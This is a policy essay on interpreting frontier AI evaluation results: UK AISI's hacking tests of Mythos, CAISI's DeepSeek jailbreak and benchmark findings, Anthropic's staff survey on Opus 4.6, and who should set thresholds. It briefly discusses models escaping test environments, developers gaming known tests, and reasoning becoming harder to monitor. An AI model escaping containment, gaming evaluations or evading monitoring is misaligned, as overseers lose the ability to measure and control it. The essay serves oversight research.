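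US officials acted before UK AISI had published anything. On April 7, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned bank executives to discuss Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* describes a private briefing for the chief executives of five systemically important banks. In an interview quoted in Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting and said it was meant to make sure the bankers knew about the risks.

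A warning of this kind doesn't need strong evidence, because it takes up only an afternoon of the banks' time and might lead them to fix flaws they should fix anyway. Officials would have needed much stronger evidence to order the banks to replace their software.

In Britain, two official letters described UK AISI's evaluation of Mythos differently. On April 15, the technology secretary and the security minister told business leaders that Mythos was "substantially more capable" at hacking than any model the institute had assessed (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). Six days later, Natalie Black of the communications regulator Ofcom wrote to operators of essential services that the same evaluation had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" (Black (2026), in *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*).

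The results can support either adverb, depending on whether an official looks at the average or at completed attacks. The average rose from 16 steps to 22, and the model was the first to take over the network. UK AISI called the model "a step up" in a field that was already improving quickly.

Neither letter repeated UK AISI's main caveat, that the simulated networks had no active defenders. Because of this, the institute couldn't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The Record contrasted the ministers' letter with these limitations. The omission probably did little harm, because the ministers recommended basic precautions such as updating software and keeping backups, which weakly defended companies need most. It would have mattered more if the ministers had cited the evaluation as grounds for restricting the model.

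Black's letter had more legal significance. She told operators to assess the risks from frontier AI in line with their existing security duties. An operator that ignored the letter and later suffered an AI-assisted attack would find it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. An evaluation with no legal force of its own can therefore affect what companies are legally expected to do, even if they never use the model.

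### What was doubling every four months?

Kendall and Jarvis also told business leaders that, by UK AISI's assessment, "frontier model capabilities are doubling every 4 months", compared with every eight months previously. That measurement covered only the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete.

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was 16 minutes. That estimate applies only to tasks like those in UK AISI's set of short hacking exercises, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A model whose time horizon doubles can handle longer tasks of this kind, but it doesn't necessarily do twice as much damage or succeed twice as often against a defended network.

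The ministers' number also differed slightly from the one UK AISI later published. In February 2026, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. The difference grows over a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 12 months |
|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI, November 2025) | 2.8 times |
| 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI, February 2026) | 5.9 times |
| 4.1 months | 7.6 times |
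| 4 months (ministers' letter) | 8 times |

4.1 and 5.0 months are the lowest and highest estimates UK AISI got by leaving out one model at a time. They show how much the trend depends on any single model, but don't account for other sources of error. UK AISI had timed experts on little more than a third of the tasks, and only six tasks were eight hours or longer, which Mythos Preview always completed.

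The ministers may have had a newer estimate that included Mythos Preview, which was well above the earlier trend. UK AISI got a figure close to theirs in similar work, calculating from METR's results that the time horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Mythos Preview included.

Readers could also misunderstand the comparison with eight months. The February estimate covers the period since late 2024, which includes months that UK AISI had already studied for its November estimate. Part of the change may therefore be a revised view of those months, and the pace needn't have doubled over the winter. The ministers' conclusion that businesses should prepare for rapid improvement holds at any of the shorter doubling times. A regulator that used the trend to predict when a model would cross a threshold would need to be more careful, since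 UK AISI says its curve is not a prediction.

### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

On September 30, 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the American models did better on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking.

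In security tests, NIST (2025) reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

The evaluators described their findings as preliminary and limited to the areas they had tested, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. But they also wrote that growing use of the models might pose a risk to application developers, consumers and national security. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went further, warning that relying on the models was "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*). Lutnick used the results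 to discourage adoption, as Senator Budd later did in his letter defending CAISI, and neither cited a threshold that DeepSeek had crossed.

The jailbreak result is most useful to a company that wants to offer customers a DeepSeek model without adding its own filters. It is less useful for judging what criminals could do, because they can download the weights and remove the safeguards. The low hacking scores are, if anything, a reason to worry less about criminals using the model. A weak model with poor safeguards may be a bad product but not a serious national security threat.

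The comparison by country also lacks a useful baseline, because it has no separate results for downloadable American models. DeepSeek publishes its weights, while models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 run on their developers' servers, so an official can't tell from the comparison whether the problem is Chinese models or downloadable ones. A rule against Chinese models would make sense if the problem were specific to them, but it would miss much of the problem if downloadable models in general shared it.

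The finding about party narratives needs a different kind of baseline. Four times as many could mean 4% of answers rather than 1%, or 80% rather than 20%, and a buyer would react very differently to the two. The finding also raises a different sort of concern from the others. Inaccurate answers are a legitimate reason to avoid a product, but a benchmark can't determine how heavily to weigh political bias against price.

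Even the summary of the findings could mislead. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* said that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in "performance, cost, security and adoption". CAISI also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Both can be true, because a product can grow quickly from a small base. The growth would matter more to an official worried about dependence on Chinese models, while the lag might reassure one worried about competition.

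CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 avoided some of these problems. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. It gave scores for each named model and included two tests whose questions weren't public, one of which was PortBench, a software test that CAISI built.

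| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 81% | 73% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 41% | 60% | 44% |

DeepSeek V4 was seven points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test but 34 points behind on the private one. The wider gap does not by itself show that DeepSeek trained its model on the public answers, because OpenAI's own smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, fell back slightly more in NIST's figures, from eight points behind to 37. Most of the difference more likely arose because the public test had become too easy to separate strong models from weaker ones. A buyer who saw only the public score would have thought DeepSeek V4 nearly as good as GPT-5.5.

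### A survey of 16 employees

Tests that were no longer informative caused a different problem for Anthropic in February 2026, when it had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research. Under the policy at the time, a model crossed this threshold if it could fully replace an entry-level researcher who worked remotely.

Anthropic had designed its automated tests to rule this out. A model that failed them clearly couldn't do the job, but one that passed still might not be able to. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. One test was to make code run faster, and Anthropic estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set of tools. Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer provided useful evidence, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff.

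The survey asked whether, with three months of improvements to its tools, the model was more likely than not to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 respondents initially gave answers that suggested the model had crossed the threshold or soon would. Anthropic contacted all five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent. It reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

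| Answer | At first | As Anthropic reported the final result | As METR described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement already possible | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely within three months | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely within three months | 11 | 16 | 15 |
| No direct answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

METR found the discrepancy in the last two columns while reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which relied on the survey. One of the five employees had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person had been answering a different question, and had counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

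METR had more serious objections to the survey itself. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance, the result would still have been 0 of 16. In the earlier cost example, safeguards were worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so a unanimous "below 50%" wouldn't have justified waiving them.

Following up only with the five who gave worrying answers could also have biased the result. If two of the 11 who answered "unlikely" had also misunderstood the question, and would have changed their answers if asked, nobody would have found out. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR also objected to the wording, because one heading introduced capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

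The sample of sixteen people was small, but a larger one wouldn't have fixed these problems. METR's own experiments with software developers made it doubt that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work. It recommended using neutral wording and letting employees answer with any percentage. It also argued that AI could greatly speed up research while people still chose its direction, so even a reliable answer about full replacement wouldn't establish how dangerous the model was.

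METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of its own test results and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Anthropic didn't have that record of public use when it released the model, so METR's agreement doesn't show that the survey was a sound basis for the decision. METR's independence was also limited, because Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

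A different finding would have changed little about the release. The threshold required strong security and a written argument that Anthropic had contained the risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic already had the security in place and published the argument on February 10 as a precaution. It acknowledged that the model was in a "gray zone". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz objected to relying on the survey but thought the model was safe to release under its existing protections. In the second part of his commentary, he warned that the process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for a more capable model.

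### Why the readings differed

The disputes arose at different points between the score and the decision, and new evidence could settle some of them more easily than others.

| Dispute | Where the readings parted | Main cause | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models and Mythos Preview | From score to capability | A narrow result read broadly | The same search of whole programs, with false alarms counted |
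| Mythos Preview's skill at finding flaws | From score to capability | A missing baseline | An older model given the same budget |
| "Capabilities are doubling" | From score to capability | A narrow result read broadly | Naming the tasks and the error range |
| DeepSeek's safety | From capability to consequence | A missing baseline and a dispute over values | Results for downloadable American models, and a stated policy aim |
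| Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research | From score to capability | Worn-out tests | Harder tests, and a survey that allows low probabilities |

Narrow results are the easiest to protect from misreading. Fort stated the limits of his experiment, and UK AISI stated the limits of its time horizons, but other people left those limits out when they repeated the results. A minister's office could have kept the meaning by writing "the length of hacking task that models can complete" instead of "capabilities".

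A missing baseline is harder to fix, because someone has to run another experiment. It can also mislead in either direction. Without a test of older models on the same budget, Anthropic's supporters could credit Mythos Preview with every flaw found, while its critics could assume that any model would have found them.

Tests that have become too easy to tell strong models apart are harder to deal with, because the problem recurs as models improve. On such tests, GPT-5.5 looked equal to Mythos Preview, and DeepSeek V4 looked nearly equal to GPT-5.5. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to rely on its employees' opinions instead. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI similarly had no definitive test of autonomy and used proxies and expert judgment. The developer usually chooses the replacement for a test that has become too easy, and does so when it already has a model ready to release.

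Disagreements over values can persist no matter how much testing is done. Suppose DeepSeek's next model resisted every jailbreak and repeated no Chinese Communist Party narratives. An official who thought American companies shouldn't depend on a Chinese supplier would still want them to avoid it, and a start-up that needed a cheap model might still want to use it. CAISI's measurements of the model's safety and price wouldn't settle how much dependence on China is acceptable.

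## Who should decide what a result means?

To turn a test result into a decision, someone has to set the threshold, choose the tests, judge the result, choose the consequence and hear any appeal. The result can't settle these choices. Each involves discretion, and the same people don't have to make all five.

| Choice | Company frameworks | State law | EU AI Act | US federal review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
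| Setting the threshold | The company | The company, apart from the compute and revenue thresholds in the statute | The company, if it signs the Code of Practice; the act sets a compute threshold that the Commission can change | The NSA director, in secret |
| Choosing the tests | The company | The company | The company, and the Commission for its own evaluations | Federal agencies |
| Judging the result | Company executives | The company, with a yearly outside audit in Illinois | The company first, then the Commission | The NSA director, on a broad reading of the order |
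| Choosing the consequence | Company executives | The company; a court can impose a penalty if it breaks its framework | The company first; the Commission can order safeguards or restrict sale | Nobody under the order; in practice, the White House by request and Commerce through export controls |
| Hearing an appeal | Nobody outside the company | A state court, once the attorney general sues | The EU's Court of Justice | Nobody under the order |

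A company bound only by its own framework makes every choice in the first column. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, objected to this after Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early-warning alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google alone had decided where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and how to respond. Newman and colleagues point out that food and drug manufacturers aren't the only judges of their own products' safety. Under the state laws, the company still makes the first three choices.

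Under federal review, the NSA director rather than the company sets the threshold, and the director also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this arrangement means nobody outside can catch a mistake. The EU divides these decisions more widely, but the Commission can still test a model, judge the result and order the remedy before any court reviews the case.

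There is a good argument that elected governments should set the threshold, since the public bears the risk, and that specialists should design the tests, since few ministers have the skills to design a hacking test.

But value judgments also affect how tests are scored. Martino Lena gives an example from the GPT-6 Astra system card. When Astra refused a task in a capability evaluation, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% by OpenAI's method, 40% if refusals count as failures, and 57% if the testers leave them out. If the threshold is 50%, the scoring method determines whether the model crosses it. OpenAI's method is the most cautious of the three, but choosing it meant deciding that missing a dangerous ability is worse than reporting one the model doesn't have.

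Companies could also set a threshold together. Constantin reported that Amodei asked Washington in September 2026 for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could coordinate on safety. A shared threshold would treat the participating companies alike, but they could choose one that they all already meet or that mainly hinders newcomers. Competition law exists partly to prevent such agreements.

### A fixed number or expert judgment?

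The best argument for a fixed numerical trigger is that people choose it before they know whom it will hurt. Once a model is ready to sell, its developer knows what a finding would cost, and so do the officials it lobbies. A fixed trigger also protects developers from arbitrary decisions by officials. If the law had required a particular test result before a suspension, Commerce couldn't have suspended Fable 5 over an unexplained concern.

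Fixed triggers are predictable too. A developer that knows which score will require safeguards can build them while it is still training the model. Companies with the same result would also have the same duties, unlike the hypothetical companies Alder and Birch under the state laws.

One argument for relying on expert judgment is that the tests are weak. If a legislature had written into law the automated research tests that became too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, developers would have had to keep using them until it amended the statute. Developers can also game a known test, which an expert may notice but a rule based only on the score can't detect. Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to expect regulators to set any fixed safety standards, because the technology changes so quickly.

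Expert judgment can also be hard for a regulator to assess. Some Anthropic employees gave worrying survey answers about Opus 4.6 and then withdrew them. They may have been right to do so, but a regulator can't easily tell whether they changed their minds on reflection or deferred to their employer.

### A model just below the cut-off

Suppose a law requires safeguards for any model that takes over a simulated network in at least half its attempts. Plover, an invented model, succeeds in nine of 20. The testers ran it as a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens. Plover was still making progress when the tokens ran out, and the testers believe it could do better.

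Under the fixed rule, Plover's score of 45% means no safeguards. One more success would have reversed the decision, so luck plays a large role. A model with a true success rate of 55% would score nine or fewer out of 20 about a quarter of the time. The testers' doubt about elicitation doesn't count, though it could matter a great deal. Newman and colleagues cite a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as single agents on a test of software vulnerabilities.

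A panel of experts could take that doubt into account and require safeguards, and on these facts it would probably be right. But the developer could fairly ask what score would have satisfied the panel. Testers can nearly always believe that more effort would raise a score, so a panel that acts on belief alone could judge any model to be over the threshold. It could also approve a rival's model with the same nine successes, and nobody could show that it had broken a rule.

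A better rule would set out in advance what happens when testers have doubts. For example, any score from 30% up to the cut-off could lead to a retest with more tokens and a team of agents, with safeguards in place until the result is known. If Plover then succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, the testers have evidence for their belief. If it succeeds in nine again, the developer can remove the safeguards. Experts would design the retest but couldn't move the cut-off. This rule is a version of the safety margin that Newman and colleagues recommend and that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must set for themselves.

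The margin means many weaker models would face a retest. A model with a true success rate of only 25% would score at least six out of 20 about 38% of the time. These extra retests are tolerable if each takes a week, but much harder to justify if each takes three months.

The margin might also be too narrow. If teamwork improved a model's success rate as much as it improved results in the study that Newman and colleagues cite, a model that first scored three out of 20 would rise from 15% to about 65%, but its first score would not have qualified it for a retest. The gain might not carry over from finding flaws to attacking networks, but testers would have to try it to find out. They would therefore need the power to ask for a retest at any score, provided they gave written reasons.

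### Who should judge the result?

The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as outside assessors under Executive Order 14409. Its candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Federal agencies would keep the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the US programme for approving cloud services.

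The Federation of American Scientists accepts that another assessor would add time and expense, but thinks the cost is manageable because the centres already have government contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time could still be a problem, because the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model and a retest like Plover's would have to fit into that period along with everything else. The centres' past work on AI and cybersecurity also doesn't guarantee that they can get the best performance out of a new model.

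A more serious weakness is that the centres would be independent of developers but not of the government. The Defense Department would sponsor the assessors, and they would be checking the work of the NSA, which is part of that department. The department has also clashed with Anthropic, one of the developers under review. If the NSA had to give Congress written reasons whenever it rejected an assessor's finding, it could still overrule the assessor, but Congress would know.

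Under licensing, private evaluators would do the work and a public body would decide who is competent to do it. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) suggest that UK AISI help set requirements for evaluators and that Britain's accreditation service certify the firms that meet them. Their proposal focuses particularly on critical national infrastructure. Certification would be less restrictive than a licence, since firms without it could presumably still work for private clients.

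If evaluators had to hold a licence, the regulator could require them to use a minimum token budget and forbid them to certify a score that was still rising when the tokens ran out. Plover's testers would then have had to continue the test or report that it was inconclusive. An evaluator that broke the rules could lose its business, which would offset some of the pressure to please the developer paying for the work.

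The main objection to licensing evaluators is that too few are qualified already. Strict requirements could exclude university researchers and small organisations, including some of the developers' best-informed critics. But if the requirements are too easy to meet, weak testing could gain official approval. Governments may also favour easy requirements to attract business. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite a British government estimate that the domestic AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030.

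Requiring a licence only for evaluations with legal effect would partly meet this objection, since anyone could still test a model and publish the results. Anthropic has circulated a looser proposal in Congress, a draft federal bill that Politico published in October 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

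### Making the choices visible

A licensed or government-funded assessor would still make judgments that outsiders can't see. Martino Lena's public taxonomy is meant to expose them. The EU's AI Office would keep a list of the points in a model's life where someone has to make a value judgment, from identifying risks to monitoring the model after release. At each point, the developer would state what it decided and on what principle. The Office could then see which developers regularly differ from the rest and ask why.

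One of her examples is an OpenAI decision that no better test could have settled. The company reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. It released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it would accept no further loss of monitorability. Under the taxonomy, OpenAI would have had to record this as a decision about acceptable risk, next to other developers' answers to the same question. Plover's entry would record that its testers stopped at 10 million tokens while progress was continuing, and a reader might notice that a rival had allowed 50 million.

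The taxonomy wouldn't require a developer to choose well. Plover's developer could disclose everything and still release the model without safeguards, or fill its entries with the vague language that already weakens company frameworks. Martino Lena answers that people can't challenge a judgment they can't see. Her answer is partly persuasive, and her proposal is practical because the next revision of the Code could include it. The Office could start with public documents, as she did. But it would still have to decide which justifications are inadequate, which would come close to setting a standard.

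### How hard should it be to stop a model?

Two American bills would settle this question in opposite ways. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would instead outlaw whole categories of system in advance under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026.

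A court hearing has advantages because a judge doesn't answer to the White House or the developer, and the government would have to produce evidence. If a similar test had applied to Fable 5 in June, Commerce could not have relied on an unexplained letter.

The word "imminent" is hard to apply to evaluation results, because an evaluation can establish what a model is able to do but seldom indicates when anyone will use that ability. Suppose Plover's retest produced 20 successes in 20 attempts. The government would have strong evidence of a dangerous capability but no evidence that a criminal group was planning an attack next week. A judge who read "imminent" strictly would have to let the release go ahead, while one who thought the risk became imminent on the day of release could stop it. A mistake would be hardest to correct for a model with published weights, because no court can recall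 them.

The test would also put the burden of proof on the government, so a developer would benefit whenever testing had been limited. The EU's standard for ordering safeguards, "serious and substantiated concern", is easier to meet with evaluation results because it doesn't require officials to predict when an attack would happen. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main AI bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Depending on the new wording, state attorneys general could lose some of their power to act as a separate check.

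The Sanders and Casar bill would leave little discretion over what follows from an evaluation result. It would ban superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Supporters can argue that no company or agency should be free to trade a danger this large against commercial benefits. Critics reply that the list is too broad, an objection Reason makes in the title of its article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026).

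Even if the law banned certain traits, someone would still have to decide whether a model had them. Suppose the law prohibited any model that could escape its test environment, and one model escaped in 1 of every 1,000 attempts. A tester who ran 20 attempts would have a 2% chance of seeing an escape, while a tester who ran 1,000 would have a 63% chance. The more careful tester would be much more likely to get the model banned, so developers would have a strong reason to hire the less careful one. To avoid this, the law would have to specify an escape rate and a minimum amount of testing, so it would contain a numerical trigger, with the strengths and weaknesses already described.

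In November, Casar named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. In a letter to the British prime minister, quoted in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), UK AISI used the term for AI that does so "without any human involvement". A company could easily avoid a ban with that definition by keeping one employee to approve each step. A broader definition might cover the coding assistants that every large developer already uses. Anthropic has had trouble defining its own threshold for automated research, which suggests that Congress would find the drafting difficult too.

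### Britain has results but no power to act on them

UK AISI can find that a model is dangerous, but it can't require the developer to act on that finding or to provide access to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute relies on companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation.

For several years, developers' goodwill was enough to give UK AISI access to models before release. In a parliamentary debate in May 2026, recorded by Westminster Brief, the government praised the institute as one of the few in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In September, however, Anthropic didn't give the institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release, as Martino Lena mentions. Later that month, the White House was reported to have asked developers to let US agencies test new models before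 UK AISI did.

British access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. SecureBio's examination of GPT-6.2 Astra took 18 days from first access to final report, so an interruption of that length can make a tester miss its only chance to examine a model before its public release.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (November 18, 2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Three concern the use of test results. The government has no statutory power to access models, developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee adds that UK AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when public and company assessments of a model differ.

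If UK AISI and Plover's developer disagreed about those nine successes, the developer could currently disregard the institute's advice and launch the model. Closing each gap would have a different effect. A right of access would let the institute run the retest itself, even if the developer preferred to leave the result alone. A duty to provide evidence before release would require the developer to explain why 45% was a fair measure of what Plover can do. A power to halt deployment would let whoever held it delay the release until the disagreement was resolved.

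A power to stop releases would need a threshold for using it. The first item on the committee's list is the lack of any definition of acceptable harm, and the committee says the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. If Parliament created the power without defining the risk, a minister would have much the same freedom that Commerce had over Fable 5.

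It is less clear that UK AISI should hold the power itself. Companies may share less with a tester that can block their products, and the committee wants to protect the voluntary cooperation that has made the institute's work possible. The institute could test and publish its findings while a separate regulator decided what to do about them. The people who design the tests would then not have to defend a commercial restriction. Britain has no obvious candidate for the separate regulator. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many British regulators deal with some harms from AI but that no single body coordinates them.

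Even a strong British law would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, outside the UK's jurisdiction. Britain could keep a product off its market, but it couldn't stop a laboratory in California from training the model or a Chinese developer from publishing the weights. A legal right of access might also force an American company to disobey either British law or a White House request. The committee therefore wants international cooperation and a convention on AI safety alongside domestic legislation.

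The government has not committed to any of these powers. In September, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out four principles before a parliamentary committee: people should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks; and AI should serve good ends. Burnham said the experts might work inside the companies.

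These principles cover who checks a developer's judgment, but not who sets the threshold or what happens if the experts find the developer's safeguards inadequate. Byrne asked whether the companies would accept them, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that he had spoken directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry thought government intervention was needed.

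UK AISI has given Burnham reason to hurry by warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). He wants the G20 countries to reach a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. He has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). That order makes sense for risks that cross borders, but Parliament could give UK AISI a right to test models sold in Britain without other countries' consent. Until it does, the institute's access will continue to depend on the companies and, as September showed, on the White House.
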